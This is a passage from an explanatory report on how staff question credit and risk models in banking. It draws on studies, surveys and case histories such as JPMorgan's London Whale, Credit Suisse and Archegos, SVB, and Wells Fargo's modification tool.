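Staff in other jobs may change a model's ratings in the opposite direction. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examined 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large American bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard rated each customer's risk from 1 to 15, and a manager could then change the rating. Managers did so often, mostly towards higher risk, and in some cases from 7 to 13. The bank judged these managers by how much risk they took on, while separate loan officers had to bring in business. At the European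 bank, where pay depended on volume, officers' edits made borrowers look safer. The two banks served different customers, but staff at both changed ratings in a direction consistent with their incentives.

Harding and Vasconcelos tried to predict what managers would do. They did not test whether the managers were right, because they had only 359 defaults and commercial lenders often renegotiate a loan before it fails. Their machine-learning models reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, using financial data and softer facts such as the quality of a borrower's management. If a bank can predict its managers' changes this well, it may be able to build some of them into the scorecard, after checking that they improve it. But some differences depended on which manager did the rating, and a bank should question those before copying them. Managers could also change a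 company's accounts before the scorecard used them, for example by revaluing property, and the data did not include these edits.

A reform in China provides better evidence on outcomes, although it concerned ratings produced by staff rather than a machine's advice. In 2002 and 2003, many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority over lending. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) found that the bank's internal risk ratings then became better predictors of loan outcomes. Officers who are personally responsible for a decision have more reason to investigate the borrower. The ratings were also more informative when the officer and the branch president who approved the loan had worked together for longer, perhaps because it is easier to pass on a doubt to someone who already knows how seriously to take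 it.

These studies support giving discretion to people who have information the model lacks and who do not profit from bad loans. The car lender's underwriters often did profit from bad loans, and the officers who edited debts at the European bank seem to have both profited from them and lacked any extra information.

### Who can depart from the traffic light in Germany

Loan records rarely show who had permission to disagree. HIIG researchers asked about this in Germany for *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and staff of the financial supervisor and the credit bureau SCHUFA. The researchers used these conversations to map the people, software and decisions involved in a loan,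 and corrected the map after each round.

Management sets the rules that the software applies. The risk analyst who receives the yellow cases can consider further criteria and decide largely independently of the software's recommendation. The bank gives the analyst this authority, so approving a poorly rated applicant is part of the job.

Front-desk advisers have less power over the result but some influence over how an application is processed. Züger and colleagues write that advisers too have a mandate to depart from recommendations, although according to HIIG's companion report they have no say over clear cases. The most likely explanation is that an adviser cannot turn a red light green but can take an unusual application out of the automated process and have it handled by hand. One adviser described a customer whom the system treated as having no income, although he had accepted severance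 pay that would cover the ten months until his pension began.

Discretion can also hurt customers. The same adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department sometimes turned down a sound business because another firm in its sector had once defaulted. A researcher the team interviewed said that some lenders refuse a loan that looks good on paper if the employee has a bad feeling about it. These refusals are hard to defend, even though the staff were not simply deferring to the software.

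Züger and colleagues identify 14 influences on these decisions, half concerning people and half technology. One of the most practical is the design of the input screen. A banking expert complained that online forms had no free-text field, so customers had nowhere to explain an unusual situation. If the nurse applies through such a form, her hospital letter may never reach an underwriter. In that case, the bank has lost the chance to question the model's output by the time the model produces it.

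Züger and colleagues recommend training to correct misunderstandings, such as advisers calling the rule-based software AI. They also suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and keep explaining it to the people involved. That would help an adviser who needs to know whether a refusal came from a rule, a missing field or the credit bureau's score.

The list includes fear of blame and pay based on loan volume. Under "error culture", Züger and colleagues also ask whether a bank openly discusses weaknesses in its decisions or discourages criticism of the system.

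The researchers do not list time pressure or legal liability as separate factors. They mention workload when they review earlier work, and argue that people should not be liable for a decision they cannot meaningfully influence. The Court of Justice raised a related concern in the SCHUFA case. The interviews do not show how often time pressure or liability changes a decision. The team also did not measure how strongly any of the 14 factors affects overrides, so the list can help a bank decide what to investigate but is little help in deciding what to fix first.

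### The refusals nobody can check

All these lending records lack repayment data for applications that did not lead to a loan. Berg and colleagues had repayment data for 116,969 loans but none for the other 125,042 applications. If the bank refuses the nurse, she cannot repay or default, so its records will not show that the refusal was a mistake.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from a bank that earns £1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses £5,000 on each default. The bank's model recommends approving 800 applications and refusing 200. An underwriter reviews the 200 and approves 20 of them.

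| Applicants | Number | Repay, or would have | Default, or would have | Does the bank find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 800 | 760 | 40 | Yes |
| Refused by the model, approved by the underwriter | 20 | 18 | 2 | Yes |
| Refused by both | 180 | 132 | 48 | No |

The underwriter only reviewed applicants whom the model considered risky, a group in which 25% would have defaulted. Of the 20 loans she approved, 10% defaulted, and together the 20 earned the bank £8,000. Her manager may wrongly conclude that she has poor judgement if the bank compares her default rate with the 5% rate on the model's approvals.

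Lending to all of the other 180 would lose the bank £108,000, because 48 of them would default. The opposite mistake is to assume that they resemble her 20, which would mean a 10% default rate and earnings of £72,000. Her success shows that she can pick good borrowers from the refused group, not that the model should have accepted the whole group. Yet 132 of the 180 would have repaid, and the bank has no way to tell who they were.

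Random assignment, as at the car lender, allows a fair comparison of two ways of lending without data on the people who would be refused under both. But it cannot identify the individual applicants who were wrongly turned away under either.

To learn more, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In this example, 20 such loans would lose about £12,000 on average, and 20 is too few for a precise answer. Some borrowers would be left with debts they could not repay, which is a serious objection to lending to them just to test a model. The bank could instead check whether refused applicants later repaid similar loans elsewhere. This is cheaper but gives weaker evidence, and it leaves out everyone other lenders also refused.

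The same gap hides whether the underwriter was wrong to refuse people the model would have approved. A bank that judges her only by defaults will count only her bad approvals against her, which gives her another reason to refuse applicants.

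## What surveys say about skills, staffing and speaking up

Surveys could reveal doubts that underwriters keep to themselves, which lending records do not show. But most surveys of AI in finance go to firms, executives or model risk managers. These respondents know how many models they have and roughly how many staff check them, but are less likely to know whether a junior colleague dares to object.

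### What firms say they understand

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the third of four surveys on machine learning by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. The 118 firms that answered included 50 UK banks, 18 international banks and 19 insurers. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partially understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers.

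These answers describe firms, not the people who use the models. If a data science team at head office understands the mortgage model, a bank can truthfully claim complete understanding even if no underwriter shares it. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method of explaining it, usually one that shows how much each input contributes to an output, but such explanations do not necessarily give the people using the model the same understanding as the specialists.

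The fourth edition of the Bank of England and FCA's survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), received responses from 196 firms. Only 105 of them completed the full survey, and most of the detailed findings rest on those 105, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from other companies. The 2024 survey worded the question differently, so the two editions cannot be compared to tell whether understanding has improved.

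Firms are also buying more of their AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. For such systems, 81% of firms relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. A contract may entitle the bank to compensation when a model fails, but it will not help an underwriter see that the model's 7% estimate of the probability of default is wrong.

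The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of highly material systems, so the figures on systems mostly reflect a few large firms. In the figures on understanding, each firm counts equally, whether it is a small lender or a global bank.

### Policies before launch, gaps afterwards

In the 2026 survey, 94% of firms reported firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central forum for AI governance or model risk. But only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. This gap matters because an underwriter normally starts using a model after its launch, when the people who approved it have moved on to the next one.

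The regulators ran the survey themselves, so firms were describing their controls to the authorities that supervise them. The published results are anonymous, but in 2024 the regulators thanked the firms' supervisors for supporting the survey. Firms therefore had a reason to appear well run, which makes their admissions of partial understanding and patchy monitoring more believable than the 94%.

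Participation was probably uneven too. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) describes an open invitation to all firms to respond by 31 July. Responding would have been easier for firms that already kept good records of their AI.

The FCA found weaknesses in firms' practices through its supervision and testing programmes. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had launched AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions. The FCA's examples do not show how common this was, or whether those firms were among the 94% with a policy. After reviewing how banks, insurers and other licensees governed AI, Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, similarly warned in 2024 that governance was lagging behind adoption.

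### More models for the same validators

*Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), by the trade publication Risk.net, covers 44 banks. Some of their model risk teams manage 25 to 74 models, while one very large US bank has 2,500 to 4,999. Risk.net found that these teams were taking on more AI work while their resources stayed flat.

Suppose a bank reviews each model every three years and a validator can finish eight reviews a year. A bank with 2,500 models would need about 104 validators, and one with 50 models would need about two. Those two would have to understand models for uses as different as mortgages, fraud detection and a chatbot. A small bank may therefore have enough validator hours but lack some of the expertise it needs, and have nobody to replace a validator who leaves.

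The consultancy McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* describes a survey covering Europe, the Middle East and Africa, in which the number of validations rose by more than 10% in a year. About 80% of banks expected more models to need validation over the next year. A team that has to do 10% more validations with the same staff has about 9% less time for each, unless it automates some of the work. McKinsey says automation can cut validation time by 30–50%, though it also advises companies on automation projects.

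A quarter of the European banks in McKinsey's survey had dedicated teams to validate generative and agentic AI, and 4% had built dedicated tools for it. The survey's percentages on generative AI are all consistent with a sample of 28 banks, in which case a quarter would be seven banks and 4% would be one.

Some of the pressure comes from how banks use the validators they have. Banks told Risk.net that lower-risk models got too much review, which the new US guidance lets American banks reduce, though some had already started. *The Model Risk Questions Senior Leaders Should Be Asking*, from the finance industry association ProSight, presents an annual survey that its Model Validation Consortium ran before the guidance changed. Nearly a third of institutions did not review their lowest-risk models on a fixed schedule, and preferred to wait until a model changed.

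Respondents from banks of all sizes told ProSight that they had too few full-time staff to work as they would ideally like. Almost any department would say this, and ProSight's article does not give the size of the shortfall or the number of respondents. More tellingly, only 2% of respondents said vendors did very well or extremely well at describing the parts of a model that the bank could not inspect, yet 96% said their institution had not ended any vendor relationship over model risk deficiencies in three years. Some banks may have persuaded their vendors to fix the problems, but vendors have little reason to give validators better explanations if they have never lost a customer over a poor one.

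### Job cuts and the people who check

Several large banks now expect AI to let them employ fewer people. In May 2026, *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, reported that HSBC was looking into cutting about 20,000 jobs in its middle and back offices, where staff control risk and process transactions. Standard Chartered planned to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030.

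The totals do not show how many of these people check a model's outputs, and a bank could keep its reviewers and cut other jobs. But the European Banking Authority's head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, told Bloomberg that when banks use AI to assess credit, people should check the results at many points in the process, not only at the end. Those checks take staff time in the offices that banks hope to shrink.

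If ten claims handlers share 400 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, they have 12 minutes for each. If the insurer cuts the team to eight and the number of flags stays the same, they have under ten minutes. The cut does no harm if better software also removes 80 false flags. An insurer should find out whether the software does this before the handlers leave.

Many executives seem to have skipped that step. Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy PwC of more than 1,000 senior executives at US financial firms. Almost eight in ten expected their workforce to shrink by at least 20% within five years, but only 42% had modelled across the company how AI would change their need for labour. At least a third therefore expected large cuts without such an estimate. Among companies that had begun modelling, only half had looked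 at how process changes would affect staffing, the part of the analysis that should include time for review.

Planned and predicted job cuts may not happen. Dorrit Brandt, who chairs the Danish finance workers' union, saw no connection between what AI can do and a plan by the bank Nordea to cut up to 1,500 jobs. The European Banking Federation doubted the larger predictions of job losses and thought labour shortages might lead banks to retrain staff instead. Nordea told Bloomberg that it was keeping appropriate human oversight in critical processes.

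### Which skills are missing

In 2024, a quarter of the firms in the British survey called a lack of talent or skills a large constraint on their use of AI, and another 32% called it a medium one. The regulators ranked the safety and robustness of AI as a bigger constraint overall, although only 19% of firms called it a large one. The talent figures don't separate shortages of programmers from shortages of reviewers.

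Participants at roundtables held by the Bank of England (2026) said that second-line risk functions remained cautious about AI, possibly because of a bottleneck in AI expertise and a wish to prove that the firm met supervisors' expectations. Several participants thought that traditional validation, which emphasises how a model turns inputs into outputs, could not continue in its current form as generative and agentic AI spread. Among ProSight's respondents, 67% named explainability as the top challenge in validating AI.

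The shortage among validators seems to be one of technical skill. Banks need validators who know enough about generative AI to design and run tests on a system whose workings nobody can fully describe. In PwC's survey, 62% of firms planned to hire people with specific AI expertise in the coming year, and 61% planned to retrain or develop existing staff. Hiring may help if banks put the new people in validation teams, but the business lines will want them too.

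The skill that front-line staff lack is harder to identify, because "AI skills" can mean using a tool, testing it or knowing when to distrust it. The Financial Services Skills Commission, a British industry body, found a 35-point gap in AI-related capabilities, and Mortgage Soup's *AI revolution at risk in financial services* says AI will affect almost every role, from mortgage brokers to directors. A broker could close part of such a gap by learning to write better prompts, but to spot a false summary of a self-employed borrower's accounts, she would also need to know what such accounts normally look like.

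None of these figures separates a shortage of product knowledge from a shortage of statistical skill, and none measures staff's confidence to argue with a model's owner. The lending studies suggest that reviewers improve on a model mainly when they have information about the customer that the model lacks. A firm that follows the surveys might therefore spend its whole training budget on AI and neglect reviewers' knowledge of customers.

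Staff are also getting less time to learn. The Financial Services Skills Commission's *Annual Skills Report 2026* (2026) finds that pressure to adapt quickly has led firms to favour short courses over longer retraining. A short course can teach a claims handler how new software works, but probably not which repair costs are plausible.

### Where future reviewers will learn the work

Underwriters and claims handlers have usually learned to spot suspicious files by working through many ordinary ones. Software handles ordinary files best, so automation could remove this way of learning.

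*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports what managers said about this kind of trade-off. The sample of 1,435 German firms came from a regular business survey by the economic institute ZEW, which contacted 11,748 firms. It covered manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and services such as tax consultancy. The sectors listed did not include banks or insurers, so the results are only a rough guide to finance. In an earlier round of the survey, about 73% of respondents were chief executives or board members.

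Each manager imagined that the firm needed extra capacity long term. Half of them, chosen at random, considered standardised work, such as maintaining data or answering recurring enquiries. The rest considered entry-level work that needed judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee.

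On a scale where 5 meant "very important", managers rated critical human review of the AI's work at 4.32 for standardised tasks and about 0.15 points higher for complex ones. They did not have to say who would do the review or how many minutes each case would get, so the high ratings show that they value review but not whether they would fund it.

Before reading the scenario, 31.3% of managers who needed entry-level staff expected AI to reduce such hiring over the next two years, and 5.5% expected AI to increase it. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced workers to supervise the AI, but 24.9% expected to hire fewer of these too, and 10.1% expected to hire more. Most managers expected no effect on either group. Evidence on whether AI has already reduced junior hiring is contested, and some researchers attribute much of the decline in junior hiring to remote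 work or a weak economy.

Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experienced workers if AI does the tasks on which juniors used to learn. In a bank, a trainee who sees only the yellow cases may have trouble learning what makes them unusual. If a trainee needs six years to become a good reviewer, a bank that stopped hiring trainees in 2026 would notice the shortage in about 2032, when the managers who made the saving may well have left. Giving trainees some green and red files to assess by hand would take time now, but it would also provide a second opinion on cases that nobody normally reviews.

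### Whether anyone speaks up

In PwC's survey, 44% of executives said their employees were worried about job security or changes to their roles, and 43% said workers used AI only when required. These answers offer some clues about why staff may not speak up. Some of the reluctant employees may have seen the AI make mistakes, which a manager might overlook by treating both the worry and the reluctance as resistance to overcome.

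Executives' attitudes could make such mistakes harder to mention. Nine in ten of the executives said companies needed to become more comfortable moving quickly, and 58% planned to tie pay directly to productivity gains from AI. An employee who stops to question an output slows down her team and may reduce her own bonus. But fear for her job might also encourage her to speak up, since finding errors is one way to prove that the bank still needs her. PwC's figures cannot show which effect is stronger because employees did not take part in the survey.

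In Britain, the Banking Standards Board, later the Financial Services Culture Board, surveyed staff from 2016 at its member firms, which also funded the board. One question asked whether employees would worry about negative consequences for themselves if they raised concerns about how the firm worked. This is close to Edmondson's idea of psychological safety, and staff can answer it far better than their managers. But the question covered every kind of concern, and someone might feel free to report a bullying colleague yet hesitate to tell the head of mortgages that his new model is wrong, or the reverse.

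Results on speaking up are also easy to misread. Suppose that 150 of a bank's 1,000 employees had a concern last year and 100 of them raised it. The bank could report that 10% of staff raised a concern, which sounds low, or that two-thirds of those with a concern raised it, which sounds much better. Neither figure shows how many employees should have been concerned about a model but trusted it too much to check its outputs.

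Another problem is that managers hear only the doubts that staff voice. Two branches might each have 20 underwriters who doubt the model once in a year. If 15 tell their manager at the first branch but only two do at the second, the second manager may sincerely report that the model works and that staff are happy with it. When a survey asks managers to rate their own oversight, some of the highest ratings could therefore come from the places where staff are most afraid to speak up.

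Testing reviewers would give better evidence than asking their managers, but Risk.net found that few banks formally evaluate whether human checks on generative AI are effective. Some of the largest banks and some newer challengers test those checks with tools, while others rely on judgement. A third of the banks keep no logs for their generative AI models, which would make it hard to reconstruct what a reviewer saw before approving a bad summary.

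A bank could combine a test with a survey. Suppose it plants 40 false statements in loan summaries, and staff report 10 of them. It then surveys the reviewers anonymously about what else looked wrong, and they correctly describe another 15. The 15 errors that nobody noticed suggest a lack of skill or time, while the 15 that people noticed but didn't report suggest that something at the bank discourages reporting, such as how managers react or how long the form takes. The bank should run the survey before it reveals the errors, because people tend to believe they noticed a mistake once someone has shown it to them.

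## Banks and lenders where challenge failed

After a serious failure, investigators can read the emails and chat messages in which staff shared their doubts, including some that few people would admit to in a survey. Often somebody had noticed the problem months or years before the bank dealt with it. In several cases the bank responded to a worrying number by changing how it calculated the number.

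### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, leaving aside the worst outcomes. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence, the model predicts a loss of more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20. VaR doesn't measure how much more the bank could lose on those days.

A simple way to calculate VaR is to take the price changes from each of the past 500 trading days, work out what each would do to today's portfolio, and rank the results. The 25th worst loss is roughly the 95% VaR. A validator can test the model by counting how often actual losses exceed its figure. Over 250 trading days she would expect 12 or 13 such losses if the model were accurate, so a single one doesn't show that it is wrong, but 30 would be strong evidence that it understates risk.

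In early 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. In January the office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit, which should have prompted it to reduce the portfolio. Instead, its managers pressed the bank's model reviewers to approve a new VaR model that was already in development and produced much lower risk estimates. The reviewers approved it at the end of the month, which brought the office back under its limit even though the portfolio was still growing.

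A task force set up by the bank reported in January 2013 that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and that staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum instead. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every result, which made the market look half as volatile as it was and lowered the VaR.

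The reviewers had seen part of the problem, the manual spreadsheets, and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate them, but it never did. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the review. It also found that the employee who built the model had never built a VaR model before and had too little help. The 2011 US guidance on effective challenge already applied to JPMorgan, and the bank's reviewers were separate from its traders, but the condition the reviewers set had no consequences when the office ignored it.

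Another model gave a better warning. In its March 2013 report, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a broader risk measure had projected a possible loss of more than $6 billion in a year. A risk officer in the Chief Investment Office dismissed this result as garbage. He had some reason to be suspicious, because the figure was far higher than earlier ones. But the new VaR figure was also a sudden change, and people in the office were much less suspicious of it.

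According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, JPMorgan disclosed on 10 May 2012 that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of the quarter. In its quarterly report the same day, the bank told investors that its disclosure controls had been effective. The losses eventually reached about $6 billion. In July, the bank acknowledged in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that judgment, execution and escalation in the office had been poor.

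A bank's account of its own failure deserves some suspicion. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, complained that the bank's task force had gone easy on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, because it said its views of him were consistent with his own conclusions about himself. The task force did write that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". The Senate investigators did not work for the bank, so their account of who was to blame is safer to rely on. The bank's account of the spreadsheet error is easier to believe, because the bank had little reason to invent such an embarrassing mistake.

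### The limits Credit Suisse stopped believing

The problem at Credit Suisse was visible before the loss. The Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion after its client Archegos Capital Management, which invested former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang's fortune, defaulted in March 2021. The board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) presents the firm's findings, which draw on more than 80 interviews and over 10 million documents and other records.

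Archegos bet on share prices through swaps, contracts in which the bank paid it any gains on a set of shares and collected any losses. The bank held margin, a deposit it could keep if Archegos failed to pay. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the standard margin on these swaps to 7.5%, from an average of about 20%. It also set the margin as a fixed dollar amount when each swap began. If the bank took $7.5 million against shares worth $100 million and the shares doubled in value, the deposit would cover only 3.75% of the position. The bank had the right to ask for more but was afraid of losing the client.

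Credit Suisse measured its risk from Archegos in two ways. Potential exposure, which is similar to VaR, was the most the bank expected to lose if the client defaulted, at 95% confidence. The limit was $20 million, but the figure was more than ten times that by April 2020 and almost $530 million by August. The other measure estimated the loss in a severe stock market crash. Its limit was $250 million, and on 22 July 2020 the estimate was $828 million.

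Staff found a reason to discount each figure. In January 2020 the bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure, and both the risk team inside the business and the independent credit risk team came to doubt the results for all clients. Their doubts may have been justified, but people who distrust a model have to get it repaired or agree on a substitute. These teams kept the model and the limit but took both less seriously.

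The business argued that a milder scenario, "Bad Week", would be fairer than "Severe Equity Crash" for estimating losses. It said that Archegos owned shares in large companies that were easy to sell, and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The credit risk team eventually agreed, but the estimated loss under "Bad Week" was still nearly twice the limit. In early 2021 the bank doubled that limit to $500 million and raised the potential exposure limit to $50 million, although its guidance set a maximum of $10 million for clients with Archegos's credit rating.

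### Where the analyst's warnings went

Around September 2020, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos warned his supervisor that the business's own risk team was short of reliable staff. Everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" and push back had left, and the team's new head had previously covered Archegos in a sales role. The supervisor agreed. When they raised the problem with the team, it said it was making progress.

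In February 2021 the analyst began to worry that Archegos held the same shares through other banks. If those banks asked for more margin too, Archegos might have to sell everything at once. He told the business's risk team and his own superiors, who put Archegos on the agenda of a senior committee.

This committee was supposed to be the escalation route. Credit Suisse had created it to examine clients whose risk was large compared with the revenue they brought in, after another fund, Malachite, collapsed in March 2020 and cost the bank $214 million. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020. It asked the credit risk team to report any changes and to bring the client back at a future meeting, but set no deadline for ending the breaches. It did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021, more than five months later.

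By then Archegos's positions at the bank totalled $20 billion, four times those of the next largest client of its kind. The committee gave the business a couple of weeks to move Archegos to margin that rose with risk, or else ask it for another $250 million. In February, software engineers had calculated that the rules Archegos already followed for its other trades would require an extra $3 billion on the swaps. The head of the business's risk team had received this number, but Credit Suisse's investigators found no evidence that he passed it to the independent risk function. If he did not, the people meant to challenge him did not know how far short their demand fell.

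Archegos ignored the request. Between 11 and 19 March it asked for $2.4 billion of its surplus collateral back, and both risk teams approved the payments. The chief executive of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer learned of the problem on the evening of 24 March, when the shares were falling and Archegos was out of cash. Neither could recall hearing of the firm before. Archegos defaulted two days later.

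The investigators found no fraud or ill intent among staff and concluded that the risk systems had mostly worked. They blamed poor competence, inadequate resources and an unwillingness to have difficult conversations. Even the independent team feared losing revenue, and its staff warned that a sudden increase in margin could irreversibly damage the relationship. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster* notes that the division's two heads each believed that the other ran the business in question.

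Staff were probably less alarmed by the breaches, and more willing to wait them out, because past ones had caused no harm. In earlier years Archegos had repeatedly exceeded a limit on how one-sided its portfolio could be, promised to come back under it, and generally done so. It had also never missed a margin call, as the head of the business's risk team reminded the committee.

Credit Suisse dismissed nine executives, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. In the earlier calculation of blame and credit, these penalties made it riskier to go along with a bad position, but they came too late to influence anyone at Credit Suisse in 2020. At that time, the analyst risked an argument with the business, while his colleagues risked very little by waiting.

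The bank paid for the investigation, and *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a Risk.net commentary, is sceptical of it because the result largely supported the bank's first response. But the British and American regulators who later investigated the losses were just as critical of how the bank ran the division, so the law firm is not the only source for the main findings.

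### Silicon Valley Bank and the convenient assumption

So far the doubts have mostly been about risks a bank was ignoring. Managers can also question a model to get rid of a result they dislike, and from outside this may look just like healthy challenge.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups in California, invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds. These lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, and the bank failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw. SVB had a model that estimated how a rise in rates would change the value of what it owned minus what it owed.

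Such a model depends on a guess about how long depositors will leave their money in the bank. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in bonds and loans and owes $90 billion in deposits. Its assets have a duration of four years, so they lose about 4% of their value, or $4 billion, if rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits have a duration too, because a customer who leaves money in a low-interest account for years becomes more valuable to the bank as rates rise. If the bank assumes its deposits have a duration of two years, it gains about $1.8 billion on them, and its overall loss is $2.2 billion. If it assumes four years, it gains $3.6 billion and the loss shrinks to $0.4 billion.

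The bank in this example owns the same bonds under both assumptions. If its depositors all leave at once, it gains nothing on the deposits and the full $4 billion loss remains.

SVB made this kind of change in 2022, when it lengthened the assumed life of its deposits. RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Federal Reserve's finding that the bank "changed its own risk-management assumptions to reduce how these risks were measured" instead of fully addressing them. SVB also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, and it failed its own tests of whether it could raise cash in a crisis.

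SVB had a study of its deposits to support the new assumption, but the Federal Reserve's reviewers considered the evidence poor, since many of the deposits were recent and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money. The argument for the assumption still had some merit, because business customers may well keep their accounts for years, and a model that ignored this would overstate the risk.

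A validator could have asked whether the bank would have adopted the same study if it had made the risk look larger. She could also have insisted that directors see the results under both assumptions for a year, along with the deposits customers actually withdrew. She could have done both without knowing which assumption was right. These steps would also have been useful at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse, which also began using measures that showed less risk while they were over their limits.

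Supervisors had doubts about SVB but did little about them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, they rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly observing weaknesses in its risk management. The letter introducing the Federal Reserve's review (2023) calls the failure a textbook case of mismanagement and also blames SVB's directors and the Fed's own supervisors. A separate review by the central bank's inspector general, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023), found that management had pursued growth without the controls to match.

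The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes part of this account. It argues that inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate increases deserve more blame, and the 2018 law that relaxed rules for midsize banks deserves less. That is a fair objection to the Fed's review of itself, but it does little to excuse SVB's managers, because a model of interest-rate risk is meant to prepare a bank for rising rates.

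### A repair that nobody checked at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's case involved a plain formula and much smaller sums, but people lost their homes. The bank used a software tool to decide which struggling borrowers qualified for a loan modification, a change in terms that makes a mortgage easier to repay. Fortune (2018) reported that between March 2010 and April 2018, the tool overstated the attorneys' fees for homeowners in foreclosure. As a result, the bank refused modifications to 870 customers who should have qualified and eventually foreclosed on about 545 of them.

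These were revised figures. Wells Fargo had first reported 625 wrong refusals, according to *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* by Gibbs Mura, the plaintiffs' law firm. The bank's first count of foreclosures was about 400.

Front-line staff had little chance of catching the error. There were about two refusals a week across the whole bank, so no single employee is likely to have noticed a pattern. To question a refusal, an employee would have needed to know the correct fee, and a plausible number on the screen gave her no reason to look it up.

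But the bank learned of the overstated fees in 2013, according to GlobeSt's *Wells Fargo Hit With $3.7B Fine From CFPB* (2022), which draws on a settlement with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It tried to correct them, then discovered in March 2018 that the correction had not worked. Someone who could order a repair had therefore heard about the problem. If the wrong refusals were spread evenly over the eight years, a repair that worked by the end of 2013 would have prevented more than half of them.

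An employee could easily have checked the repair by taking 50 files at random and working out the fees by hand. Even if the fault affected only 5% of files, she would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one example. It would also have made sense to ask whoever reported the problem in 2013 whether it had gone away.

The bank had little financial reason to hurry. It first set aside $8 million to compensate customers, or between $9,000 and $13,000 for each wrong refusal, depending on the count used. It paid more later, under pressure from a lawsuit. In October 2020, a judge approved an $18.5 million settlement for a class of more than 500 borrowers who had lost their homes, according to Gibbs Mura's *Wells Fargo Loan Modification Lawsuit*. The bank admitted that it should have offered them modifications but denied breaking the law. A supplemental settlement brought the total to $40.3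 million in January 2022, according to Shaak's *Class Action Lawsuit Argues Wells Fargo Needs to Do More for Consumers*.

The CFPB looked at a wider set of errors and found in its *Consent Order* (2022) that Wells Fargo had wrongly denied mortgage modifications to qualified borrowers. National Mortgage Professional's *'Rinse-Repeat Cycle'* reports that the CFPB counted thousands of these denials over at least seven years. Mortgage borrowers affected by the denials or by miscalculated fees received at least $195 million. The count of 870 therefore reflects only the damage from one faulty formula.

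### Apple Card and the customers who complained

In November 2019 a customer, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson, complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, was 20 times his wife's. PYMNTS's *Apple, Goldman Cleared Of Unlawful Lending Discrimination Claims* quotes a Goldman spokesman's reply that the algorithm considered creditworthiness and not gender, age or race. That reply did not rule out bias against women, because an algorithm can disadvantage them without using gender as an input.

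The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). According to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021), the department found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a characteristic such as sex) or unlawful disparate impact (unjustified harm to one group from a neutral-looking rule).

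MacRumors' *Investigation Clears Goldman Sachs of Apple Card Gender Bias* (2021) reports that the regulator did criticise the bank for shortcomings in customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, which had undermined consumers' trust. PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* includes a complaint that it was hard to reach a person who could correct a decision.

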